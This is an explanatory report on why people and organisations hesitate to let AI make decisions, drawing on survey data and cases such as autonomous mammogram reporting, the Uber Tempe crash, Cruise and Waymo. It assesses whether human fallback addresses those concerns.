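# Why people hesitate to let AI make decisions, and whether human fallback answers the worry

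## What an AI decision, an unsafe decision and a human fallback are

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now helps decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims look fraudulent and whether an X-ray shows disease. Many organisations that use its advice, and many people affected by the decisions, are still reluctant to let it make them, because it is sometimes wrong and some of its mistakes are dangerous. The main proposed remedy is to have a person take over when the software fails or its output is uncertain.

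European breast screening programmes have two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read every mammogram, although about 97% turn out normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports the clearly normal ones without a radiologist reading them. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist, and no programme has to adopt the new mode, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Each programme must now decide whether software may report a mammogram as normal without any doctor seeing it.

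Vara's product is an AI decision system, meaning software that uses a statistical or learned model to choose an outcome or action, or to recommend one that people normally follow. An unsafe decision is one that exposes someone to serious harm, whether or not the harm follows. If the software clears a mammogram that shows a tumour, the decision is unsafe even if the woman happens to notice a lump a month later and recovers. Many mistakes are not unsafe. If the software sends a healthy woman's scan to a radiologist, who sees nothing wrong with it, the error only takes a few minutes of the doctor's time.

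### Advice, delegation and acceptance on conditions

Most medical imaging software only advises. Older products, on sale since the early 2000s, mark a region of the image for the radiologist to look at. Newer ones also rate how suspicious the region is. Vara uses "autonomous" only for software that reports a case in place of a radiologist. By that standard, medicine already had autonomous AI in 2018, when American regulators authorised a system that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease.

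The line between advice and a delegated decision is blurred in practice, because software can determine the outcome even when a person formally makes the final choice. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the cause, her doctors, who had the authority to override the system, were afraid to do so, and she went without the medication. The definition above therefore includes recommendations that people normally follow.

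A good result for AI advice also does not automatically carry over to delegation. Vara points to PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists read 260,739 of the cases with AI support. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. But The Next Web notes that PRAIM tested AI as an aid to double reading, and that the radiologists chose when to use it. The study is therefore decent, though not randomised, evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but much weaker evidence about how well AI would do on scans that no radiologist sees.

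People can accept AI and still hesitate to let it make decisions. Britain's National Health Service (NHS), for example, has begun a three-year trial of AI in breast screening, involving nearly 700,000 women, to find out whether one specialist with AI can do most of the work that now takes two. The NHS has accepted AI on conditions. NHS England promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that a specialist will still see every scan, and women can opt out. LBC reports in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that all clinical decisions stay with NHS staff.

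British law currently requires a human operator to sign each chest X-ray report. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain this requirement and set out what they would want before it was lifted. The software should do at least as well as the professional standard for human reporters. The profession or its regulators should agree on what counts as a "normal" X-ray, which is hard to define because what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease differs from what is normal for a healthy twenty-year-old. Patients should be able to opt out, and the treating clinician should be able to ask for a radiologist's opinion. The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. These figures need some care, because the paper attributes them to Britain's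 Royal College of Radiologists but references an article in an American journal.

Anyone proposing a remedy has to know which attitude they are dealing with. A better safeguard can persuade a hospital that is waiting for one, but it won't persuade a hospital that objects to machines judging patients at all.

### How often a system errs and how bad its errors are

People who compare an AI with a human tend to compare error rates. This can mislead badly. Imagine that system A makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and that each error does 100 units of harm, while system B makes 30 errors in 1,000 and each does 10 units. Then

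- system A does 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of harm;
- system B does 30 × 10 = 300 units.

System A errs a third as often and does more than three times the damage. In general, if *p* is a system's error rate and *c* the average cost of one of its errors, the expected harm per decision is *p* × *c*. System A's errors cost ten times as much as B's, so A becomes the safer system only once it errs less than a tenth as often, which here means fewer than 3 errors in 1,000. (The "units" conceal a judgement, of course. Somebody has to say how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, and no formula will do that for them.)

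Screening is an extreme case because disease is so rare. Going by the PRAIM detection rates, a program that labeled every mammogram normal would be right more than 99 times in 100, even though it would miss every cancer.

At least one real AI system has made worse mistakes than people. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays as showing something remarkable. The hospitals' own radiology reports had missed 158 of these, a sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that a reader catches) of 87.2%. The researchers then set the AI's threshold so that it missed the same number, and a radiologist graded every miss by its likely consequence for the patient, without knowing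 whether the AI or a colleague had made it. The AI's misses were more severe on average. Plesner thought this was probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation when they read an image and the AI does not.

To compensate for the AI's more serious errors on chest X-rays, the researchers set it to miss fewer abnormal images. At a sensitivity of 98% or more, the software would miss at most about 25 of the 1,231 abnormal images, and its rate of critical misses fell below that of the radiology reports. But it could also clear fewer images, between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, depending on how strictly the researchers set it. Plesner still wanted a trial on incoming patients before widespread use.

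Counting errors without considering their severity can also make humans look better than they are in comparison with AI. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study of ChestLink, a product that reports normal chest X-rays. Of the 9,821 X-rays that the software confidently reported as normal, clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426, or 4.3%. Only 15 of those disagreements, 0.15% of the total, were clinically significant. The 0.15% is a better measure of safety, but it depends on the clinicians' reports being correct, and the Danish figures show how inaccurate such reports can be.

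### Human fallback and its three moments

Human fallback means that a person decides or takes control when the AI is unsure, fails or is challenged. The handover is when the case, or control of a machine, passes from the AI to the person. Fallback can happen before a decision takes effect, while the system is operating, or afterwards, and what the person can still correct depends on the timing.

Before the decision takes effect, the person's job is to review the case. When Vara's software does not classify an examination as clearly normal, a radiologist reads it and decides. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a system should itself propose deferring to a human when it is highly uncertain about a case. The great advantage of review is that it happens before anyone has been harmed, but it depends on the software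 flagging the doubtful cases. If the software confidently classifies a tumour as healthy tissue, the examination never reaches the radiologist.

Takeover happens while the system is running, as when a driver grabs the wheel of an automated car. Vara has built a slower version for a whole clinic. Its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes in mammography hardware, daily performance signals and the rates at which a site detects cancers and recalls women for further tests. When the signals leave set limits, the site goes back to full reading by radiologists. Vara compares this to a pilot taking back control from the autopilot. The comparison is a bit generous, because a pilot who takes over in time saves the passengers on board, whereas a drop in a clinic's detection rate shows up only after a run of cases. Going back to human reading protects the women who come next, but someone would have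 to reopen the earlier scans to help those the software had already cleared.

Once a decision has taken effect, the remaining fallback is an appeal to a person. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gives the example of a fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with small discrepancies in their files. They had wages withheld and tax returns seized, with no chance to explain themselves to anyone. An appeal would have helped them, provided it corrected the wrong decision everywhere it had spread. The Office asks that the new decision be entered in every part of the system and that the consequences of the old one be undone.

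But people can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against. Someone whose wages stop will notice, but a woman whose letter says her mammogram is normal has no reason to challenge it, and if the letter is wrong she may find out only years later. To catch silent errors like this, Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal, since the usual audits stop working once radiologists are out of the process. Even people with grounds for complaint may keep quiet. Oesterling and colleagues warn that a machine's reputation for impartiality can discourage people from asking for a human when it would be in their interest.

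Opting out is similar to fallback, but someone who opts out goes to a human from the start, instead of after the AI has given an uncertain result or failed.

### The Blueprint's fallback principle

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an early official statement of the idea in the United States, in October 2022. The last of its five principles, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", covers all three moments. Under it, automated systems in sensitive fields should not intervene directly in high-risk situations such as sentencing or medical care until a person has considered the case. Where time is critical, as when a system controls access to buildings or can withhold wages, human help should be available immediately and if possible before the harm occurs. Afterwards, people should be able to contest a decision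 and get a timely remedy from a person. The office also wanted the staff involved to be trained regularly and waiting times to be published. It conceded that people make mistakes too and that a human fallback will not always have the right answer.

The document was a non-binding white paper, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and guidance from the federal budget office built on it, according to Oesterling and colleagues. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. The White House immediately took the Blueprint down, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, which also credits it with a profound influence on state and local laws. The Conference Board, a business research group, judged the Blueprint "likely no longer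 operative", although it never had legal force.

### Trusting too little and trusting too much

Researchers define algorithm aversion as a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Experiments have found both. Performance includes how much harm mistakes do, so someone who prefers a radiologist to software whose mistakes do more harm is not showing algorithm aversion, even if the software makes fewer of them.

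Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Of the decisions to which a well-calibrated system gives 90% confidence, 90% are right. Fallback depends heavily on calibration, because a system that gives high confidence to a wrong decision provides no signal to hand it over to a human. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It threatens fallback because a reviewer who has seen the software get hundreds of cases right may stop examining the next one carefully. A hospital can have both aversion and automation bias if its board refuses to delegate decisions to AI while its staff accept the software's advice with too little checking.

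People disagree about whether reluctance to let AI make decisions is justified. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it, and that AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers. A radiologist would then see only the scans that the software had flagged. In Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replies that reading by AI alone would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Most of the profession seems to agree with Suhail, though the evidence is only an informal poll. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents agreed that current AI is not good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely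 by itself, and 31.6% sided with a radiologist who thinks that it is. Hesitation wastes money and perhaps lives if Katz is right, but it is saving lives if Suhail is.

The other dispute is about whether human fallback is a sound remedy. The person in reserve must catch dangerous errors, and the arrangement must persuade hesitant people to use the system. Fallback could easily do one without the other. For example, a reviewer who approves everything might reassure the public without catching any errors.

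## How many people and organisations hold back, and how safe they want AI to be

Most American adults now use AI, but very few would let it make an important decision about a person on its own. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 72% of whom had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, without human supervision, who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients have a medical procedure first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% didn't want AI used at all. A market research company recruited the respondents online to fill quotas instead of drawing them at random, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. But Rutgers found much the same in New Jersey in 2025, when 7% to 9% would let AI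 make final decisions of this kind.

Britain looks similar. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports that 74% of 1,000 consumers had used AI in the past six months, while 14% would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous systems. EY is a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Its release does not include the wording of the question, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind, such as a shopping assistant or a robot surgeon.

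The largest international survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it. The school worked with KPMG, another firm that sells AI advice. The answers are also almost two years old, which is a long time in this field.

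Medicine offers the clearest measurement of what a human in reserve is worth to people. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes a survey of 5,330 American adults by the pollster Gallup and West Health, a health policy organisation. Some 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Without a doctor's review, the figure was 9%. Gallup also asked about two particular tasks:

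| Share who would be comfortable | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with help from AI | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing X-rays or MRI scans | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

The first two columns are almost the same. Patients seem to care little whether the doctor or the AI makes the first decision, as long as a doctor can change it. Only 36% of the 1,007 clinicians in a parallel survey expected most of their patients to be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override.

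Broader questions produce more negative answers that are harder to use. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did 64% in an AP-NORC poll that October, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Someone can think this because of job losses or data centres and still be happy for software to read their X-ray. More usefully, Pew Research Center asked about control in a June 2026 survey and found that 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, and 53% thought they had little or no say.

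### What organisations delegate

Large companies let AI act on its own much more than the public would like. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, apparently for the IT consultancy Avanade, whose chief executive commented on the results. In each of five categories of AI, more than half said their teams' systems can act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.

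That is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because one of the five categories is robotic process automation, which usually means software that follows fixed steps, such as copying invoices into a ledger. A company that lets it run unattended has delegated very little judgement. The managers were also reporting what they believed their own teams were running. Many firms also have no AI to delegate to. Across the countries with data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023, according to figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cited in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026).

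In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, but the same share also wanted faster authorisation of AI projects so that they could stay competitive. Their unease has some basis, since among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% had lost visibility or control of their systems or of what their AI agents were permitted to do. Hale (2026), in *Many companies are struggling to fully trust AI at work*, describes trust as the biggest barrier to AI at work, especially where no human is involved.

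Yet many managers act on AI output that nobody has properly checked. In a survey of British business leaders by GWI, a consumer research company, 56% had relied on AI for a major decision and later found that what it told them was wrong or misleading. Only 29% verified AI output most of the time, and 36% cross-checked it with a different AI tool, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Cross-checking with another tool is better than no check, but two models can make the same mistake. Of the leaders surveyed, 84% rated the risk of basing decisions on inaccurate AI insight as significant.

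ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* describes another British survey, in which 62% of leaders used AI to make the majority of their decisions and 70% second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with the AI's. More than a quarter used AI for hiring and firing. Confluent, a company that sells real-time data, paid for the survey, and 91% of respondents said they would feel more confident if AI had such data. GWI sells research on real consumers, and its chief executive concluded that leaders need more evidence from real people. These commercial interests don't make the numbers false, but they are reasons to treat them as rough.

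### Why behaviour runs ahead of trust

In Britain, 74% of people use AI but 14% would rely on it alone. These figures are largely consistent, because people can use AI without relying on it alone. EY's users include people who asked for a driving route or talked to a customer support chatbot. They could look at the answer and ignore it, unlike a job applicant who has been rejected by AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers survey, also distinguishes between using a tool and trusting it fully. Some people also have little choice about using AI. In her survey, 31% of employed Americans said that their job required it.

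Some people do contradict themselves, however, and survey figures can show the minimum share who do. *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (Lindell, 2026) reports an Ohio State University poll in which 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their healthcare, down from 52% in 2024, while 51% had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional. The poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). Even if all of the 42% were among the 51%, 9% of adults relied on AI for their own health but were not open to it in their care. By the same reasoning, at least 20% of people in the Melbourne study used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

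Convenience probably explains much of this. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that only 4% of Americans who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, but about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using it. A doctor's appointment takes time and money, while a chatbot answers immediately. Managers are in a similar position. In the Confluent survey, 62% complained of not having enough time to analyse data before a decision was due. Checking is slow, and skipping it usually has no visible consequence that day. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% in the Melbourne study relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

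The people who delegate decisions to AI are also often not the ones affected by the result. A manager who sorts applicants with AI saves an afternoon, while a mistake mostly harms the applicant. Rank may matter too. In a survey reported by Peck (2026) in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves.

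Finally, people can delegate without noticing. Tony Bader, a technology executive writing for the World Economic Forum, describes a recruiter who studies a shortlist that AI has drawn up and approves the final choice. The recruiter would sincerely tell a pollster that a human makes the decisions, even though the AI has already ruled out candidates the recruiter never sees.

In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), only 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention in the past six months. People were more willing to delegate when the stakes were lower. For redeeming discounts and loyalty offers, 36% preferred AI that acts by itself, compared with 14% for financial investments.

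### Errors, privacy and jobs

A person who takes over when the AI fails can correct a wrong diagnosis, but can do little for someone who objects to AI because it might leak their medical records or take their job. So it matters how much of the reluctance comes from fear of errors. Few surveys ask respondents to choose between reasons, but one did something almost as useful by asking about an AI that makes no errors.

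In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 randomly selected American adults what they would rather rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone and 81% chose a combination of both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI.

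The 81%'s answer doesn't show that they distrust the machine. They may just think that two readers catch more than one does, which is the reasoning behind double reading in European breast screening. Their answer does show that proof of accuracy would not persuade most people to give up the human. Error rates can't explain why the 14% chose the less accurate reader, though how serious the errors are might, as with the Danish chest X-rays.

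Pollsters have also asked about reliability and principle separately for military decisions. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, published figures in which 75% of Americans agreed that AI is not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. At least 54% must have agreed with both statements, and more reliable AI would address only the first of their objections.

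When pollsters ask about AI in general, people report other worries more often than errors. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 American adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The most common worry was personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online at 61% and jobs at 58%. The closest question to one about errors concerned the accuracy of news and information online, where 51% expected a negative effect. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found a similar order. In that poll, 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% see a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Another worry, which better accuracy would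 not address, is that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 62% see a high risk of that.

The order reverses when people talk about AI in their own medical care. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 posts from medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight was the concern in 31.6% of the posts and clinical safety in about 29%, while personally identifying information accounted for 1.7%. The researchers had selected posts about security, privacy and trust, so complaints about cost or jobs were unlikely to appear. Reddit users are also not a sample of patients, and some of these communities are for healthcare workers. The contrast with the general polls still makes sense, because people tend to associate AI in general with data harvesting and layoffs, but worry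 about a missed tumour when an AI is about to interpret their own scan.

Cost seems to draw people towards AI more than it puts them off. In EY's international survey, 57% were looking for lower prices or better value from organisations that use AI.

### How much safer than a human driver

None of these surveys shows how good an AI would have to be before people accepted its decisions. Driving is the best area in which to study this, because accidents can be counted and most adults can compare the AI's driving with their own.

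Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 people. The first used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half chose the minimum level of safety at which they would ride in a self-driving Uber or Lyft, and the other half did the same for a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. The scale ran from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) through 50 (half as many) to 100 (none). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

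The participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Someone who gives that answer believes she has 34 accidents for every 100 that an average driver has. A car that is 50% safer than average would have 50, so by her estimate it is nearly one and a half times as dangerous as she is. Her belief is probably false, but given that belief, it is reasonable for her to refuse to ride in the car.

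The data fit this explanation. At the 50% level, people who thought they drove more safely than the self-driving car had less than a quarter of other people's odds of accepting it, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and education. But the explanation is a little odd for a taxi, where somebody else drives either way. Another possible explanation is that people who drag one slider far to the right also drag the next one there.

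It is also possible for most drivers to be safer than average, if a few terrible ones cause a large share of the accidents. The second study, with 896 Americans, therefore used ranks, since only half of drivers can be in the safer half. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. At all but the lowest levels of safety, fewer people would ride with the self-driving car than with an equally safe human. This is algorithm aversion as defined earlier, at least in what people say. The exact levels deserve some caution, because participants were given an explanation of safety as a percentage reduction in the risk of dying but had to answer with a rank among drivers.

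In the third study, the researchers recruited 1,925 online workers in May 2018 and tried to change the minds of half of them by telling them about the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average, using driving as one example. This lowered their average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also made them less demanding of human drivers, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

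Overconfidence is associated with demanding more safety but may not cause it, so correcting it is unlikely to get many more people into driverless taxis. Overconfidence also doesn't explain the 11-point difference between car and human, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two questions.

These numbers were collected at a bad time for the self-driving car industry. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. They also cite a 2017 Pew survey that asked reluctant people for their reasons. Lack of trust (42%) and safety (30%) were far more common than the pleasure of driving (9%), so fear of errors probably matters more here than it does in attitudes to AI in general. The participants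 were also setting a standard for a product that almost none of them had tried.

More people have tried it now. In EY's 2026 survey, 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi in the past six months, compared with 5% a year earlier, although some of them may have counted cars that only assist the driver. Most people still want the assistant. For navigating a motor vehicle, 19% preferred AI that acts by itself, 58% preferred AI that helps and 24% wanted no AI. ("Navigating" could mean steering or just finding the way, so this is a loose measure of trust in driverless cars.)

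People may trust self-driving cars more after riding in one. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable. Surveys of other AI also link use with trust. The research organisation NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 80% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. But people who trust AI are more likely to use it in the first place, so these surveys can't show whether use increases trust. A better test would be to offer free rides to randomly chosen people and question them before and after.

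Using AI also seems to leave some objections unchanged. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of heavy AI users expected it to harm privacy, compared with 68% of people who had not used it in the past month. A smooth trip in a self-driving car might convince a passenger that the car can drive, but not change her mind about the company that records where she goes.

A passenger learns less about a self-driving car's safety from a ride than she may think, because even bad human drivers complete nearly all their trips without a crash. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish how much safer self-driving cars are than human drivers. They also warn that passengers who lose their fear may come to trust the car too much.

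## The failures behind the reluctance

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Polls taken soon afterwards found that more Americans were afraid to ride in self-driving cars than before. Investigators have since documented several other failures of automated decisions in almost as much detail. In some of these cases, nobody was in a position to catch the mistake.

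### The Uber test car in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, pushing a bicycle across the road. The car needed less than 30 metres to stop once the software was braking as hard as Uber allowed.

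The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before changing to a bicycle. It used an object's earlier positions to predict where the object was going, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, so after each change it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel with the traffic in the next lane, and the car kept going.

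The car predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The employee was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had programmed the car to slow down only gently in that situation and sound an alarm. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

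The basic mistake was the prediction rather than the delay, because the car could have stopped easily during the 4.4 seconds before the delay began.

The employee was almost the only safeguard left, because Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer could see a pedestrian at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

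It also blamed Uber. In autumn 2017 the company cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had good reason to know that its operators were an unreliable fallback.

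Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and 25 mph, with two employees in each car. It had also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers who have studied one crash for months should be able to prevent it.

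### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped.

The Cruise robotaxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from reports Cruise commissioned. The car pulled towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because the software detected a wheel slipping; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time.

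Developers design automated cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state such as being stopped in a safe place, when they can't continue. Pulling over was supposed to be a safe way to do this. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had wrongly classified the collision as a lateral one, so it made the car pull out of traffic instead of staying still.

The human fallback was a team of contractors in Arizona who could connect to a car remotely. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could "see and hear the bumps", but the car was already pulling over. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a car that has probably just struck a person should at least need the remote team's permission before it moves again. That seems right, because the car was already stationary and waiting would have done little more than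 block a lane. Cruise did have a reason to clear its cars quickly, though, because the city had complained that they obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

Koopman also disputes the idea that the Nissan's driver was the only problem. The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the car sped up slightly. It would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered the lane.

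California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and nobody told them about the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and released its report (Cruise, 2024). The firm found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but internet problems had probably got in the way. Because the employees planned to rely on the video, they never mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead, but it interviewed only Cruise's side and could not establish which video the department had seen.

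Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide on 26 October and recalled the software on 950 of them. It later dismissed many of its leaders and then 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025, knowing that freeways would be different. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of the company's engineering directors pointed to construction, police activity and the greater severity of collisions at higher speeds.

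Construction and police activity caused the next failures. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A passenger whose car went through a construction zone that month said it sped up and he thought he was going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

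Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled the software on 3,871 cars and updated it, then resumed the rides on 25 June. It also gave cars that entered a construction zone more access to remote human help. But the problem came back. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures.

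California's regulator, the DMV, cited slightly earlier incidents. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market. It filed another recall on 19 November, before it had a finished remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

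Nobody was hurt in these closures, but the decisions were still unsafe because driving at speed through a construction zone endangers the people working there. The state's response was much narrower than it had been with Cruise. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where, by its own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and it can test on freeways with an employee at the wheel.

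Remote assistance is a poor safeguard here, partly because it is too slow. Cruise's remote staff took roughly five seconds to connect, and a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in that time. The software also has to recognise a problem before it requests help, so a construction zone it hasn't recognised triggers no request, just as a confidently misread mammogram wouldn't. Nobody should plan on the kind of human intervention seen in the highway patrol incident, when a police officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

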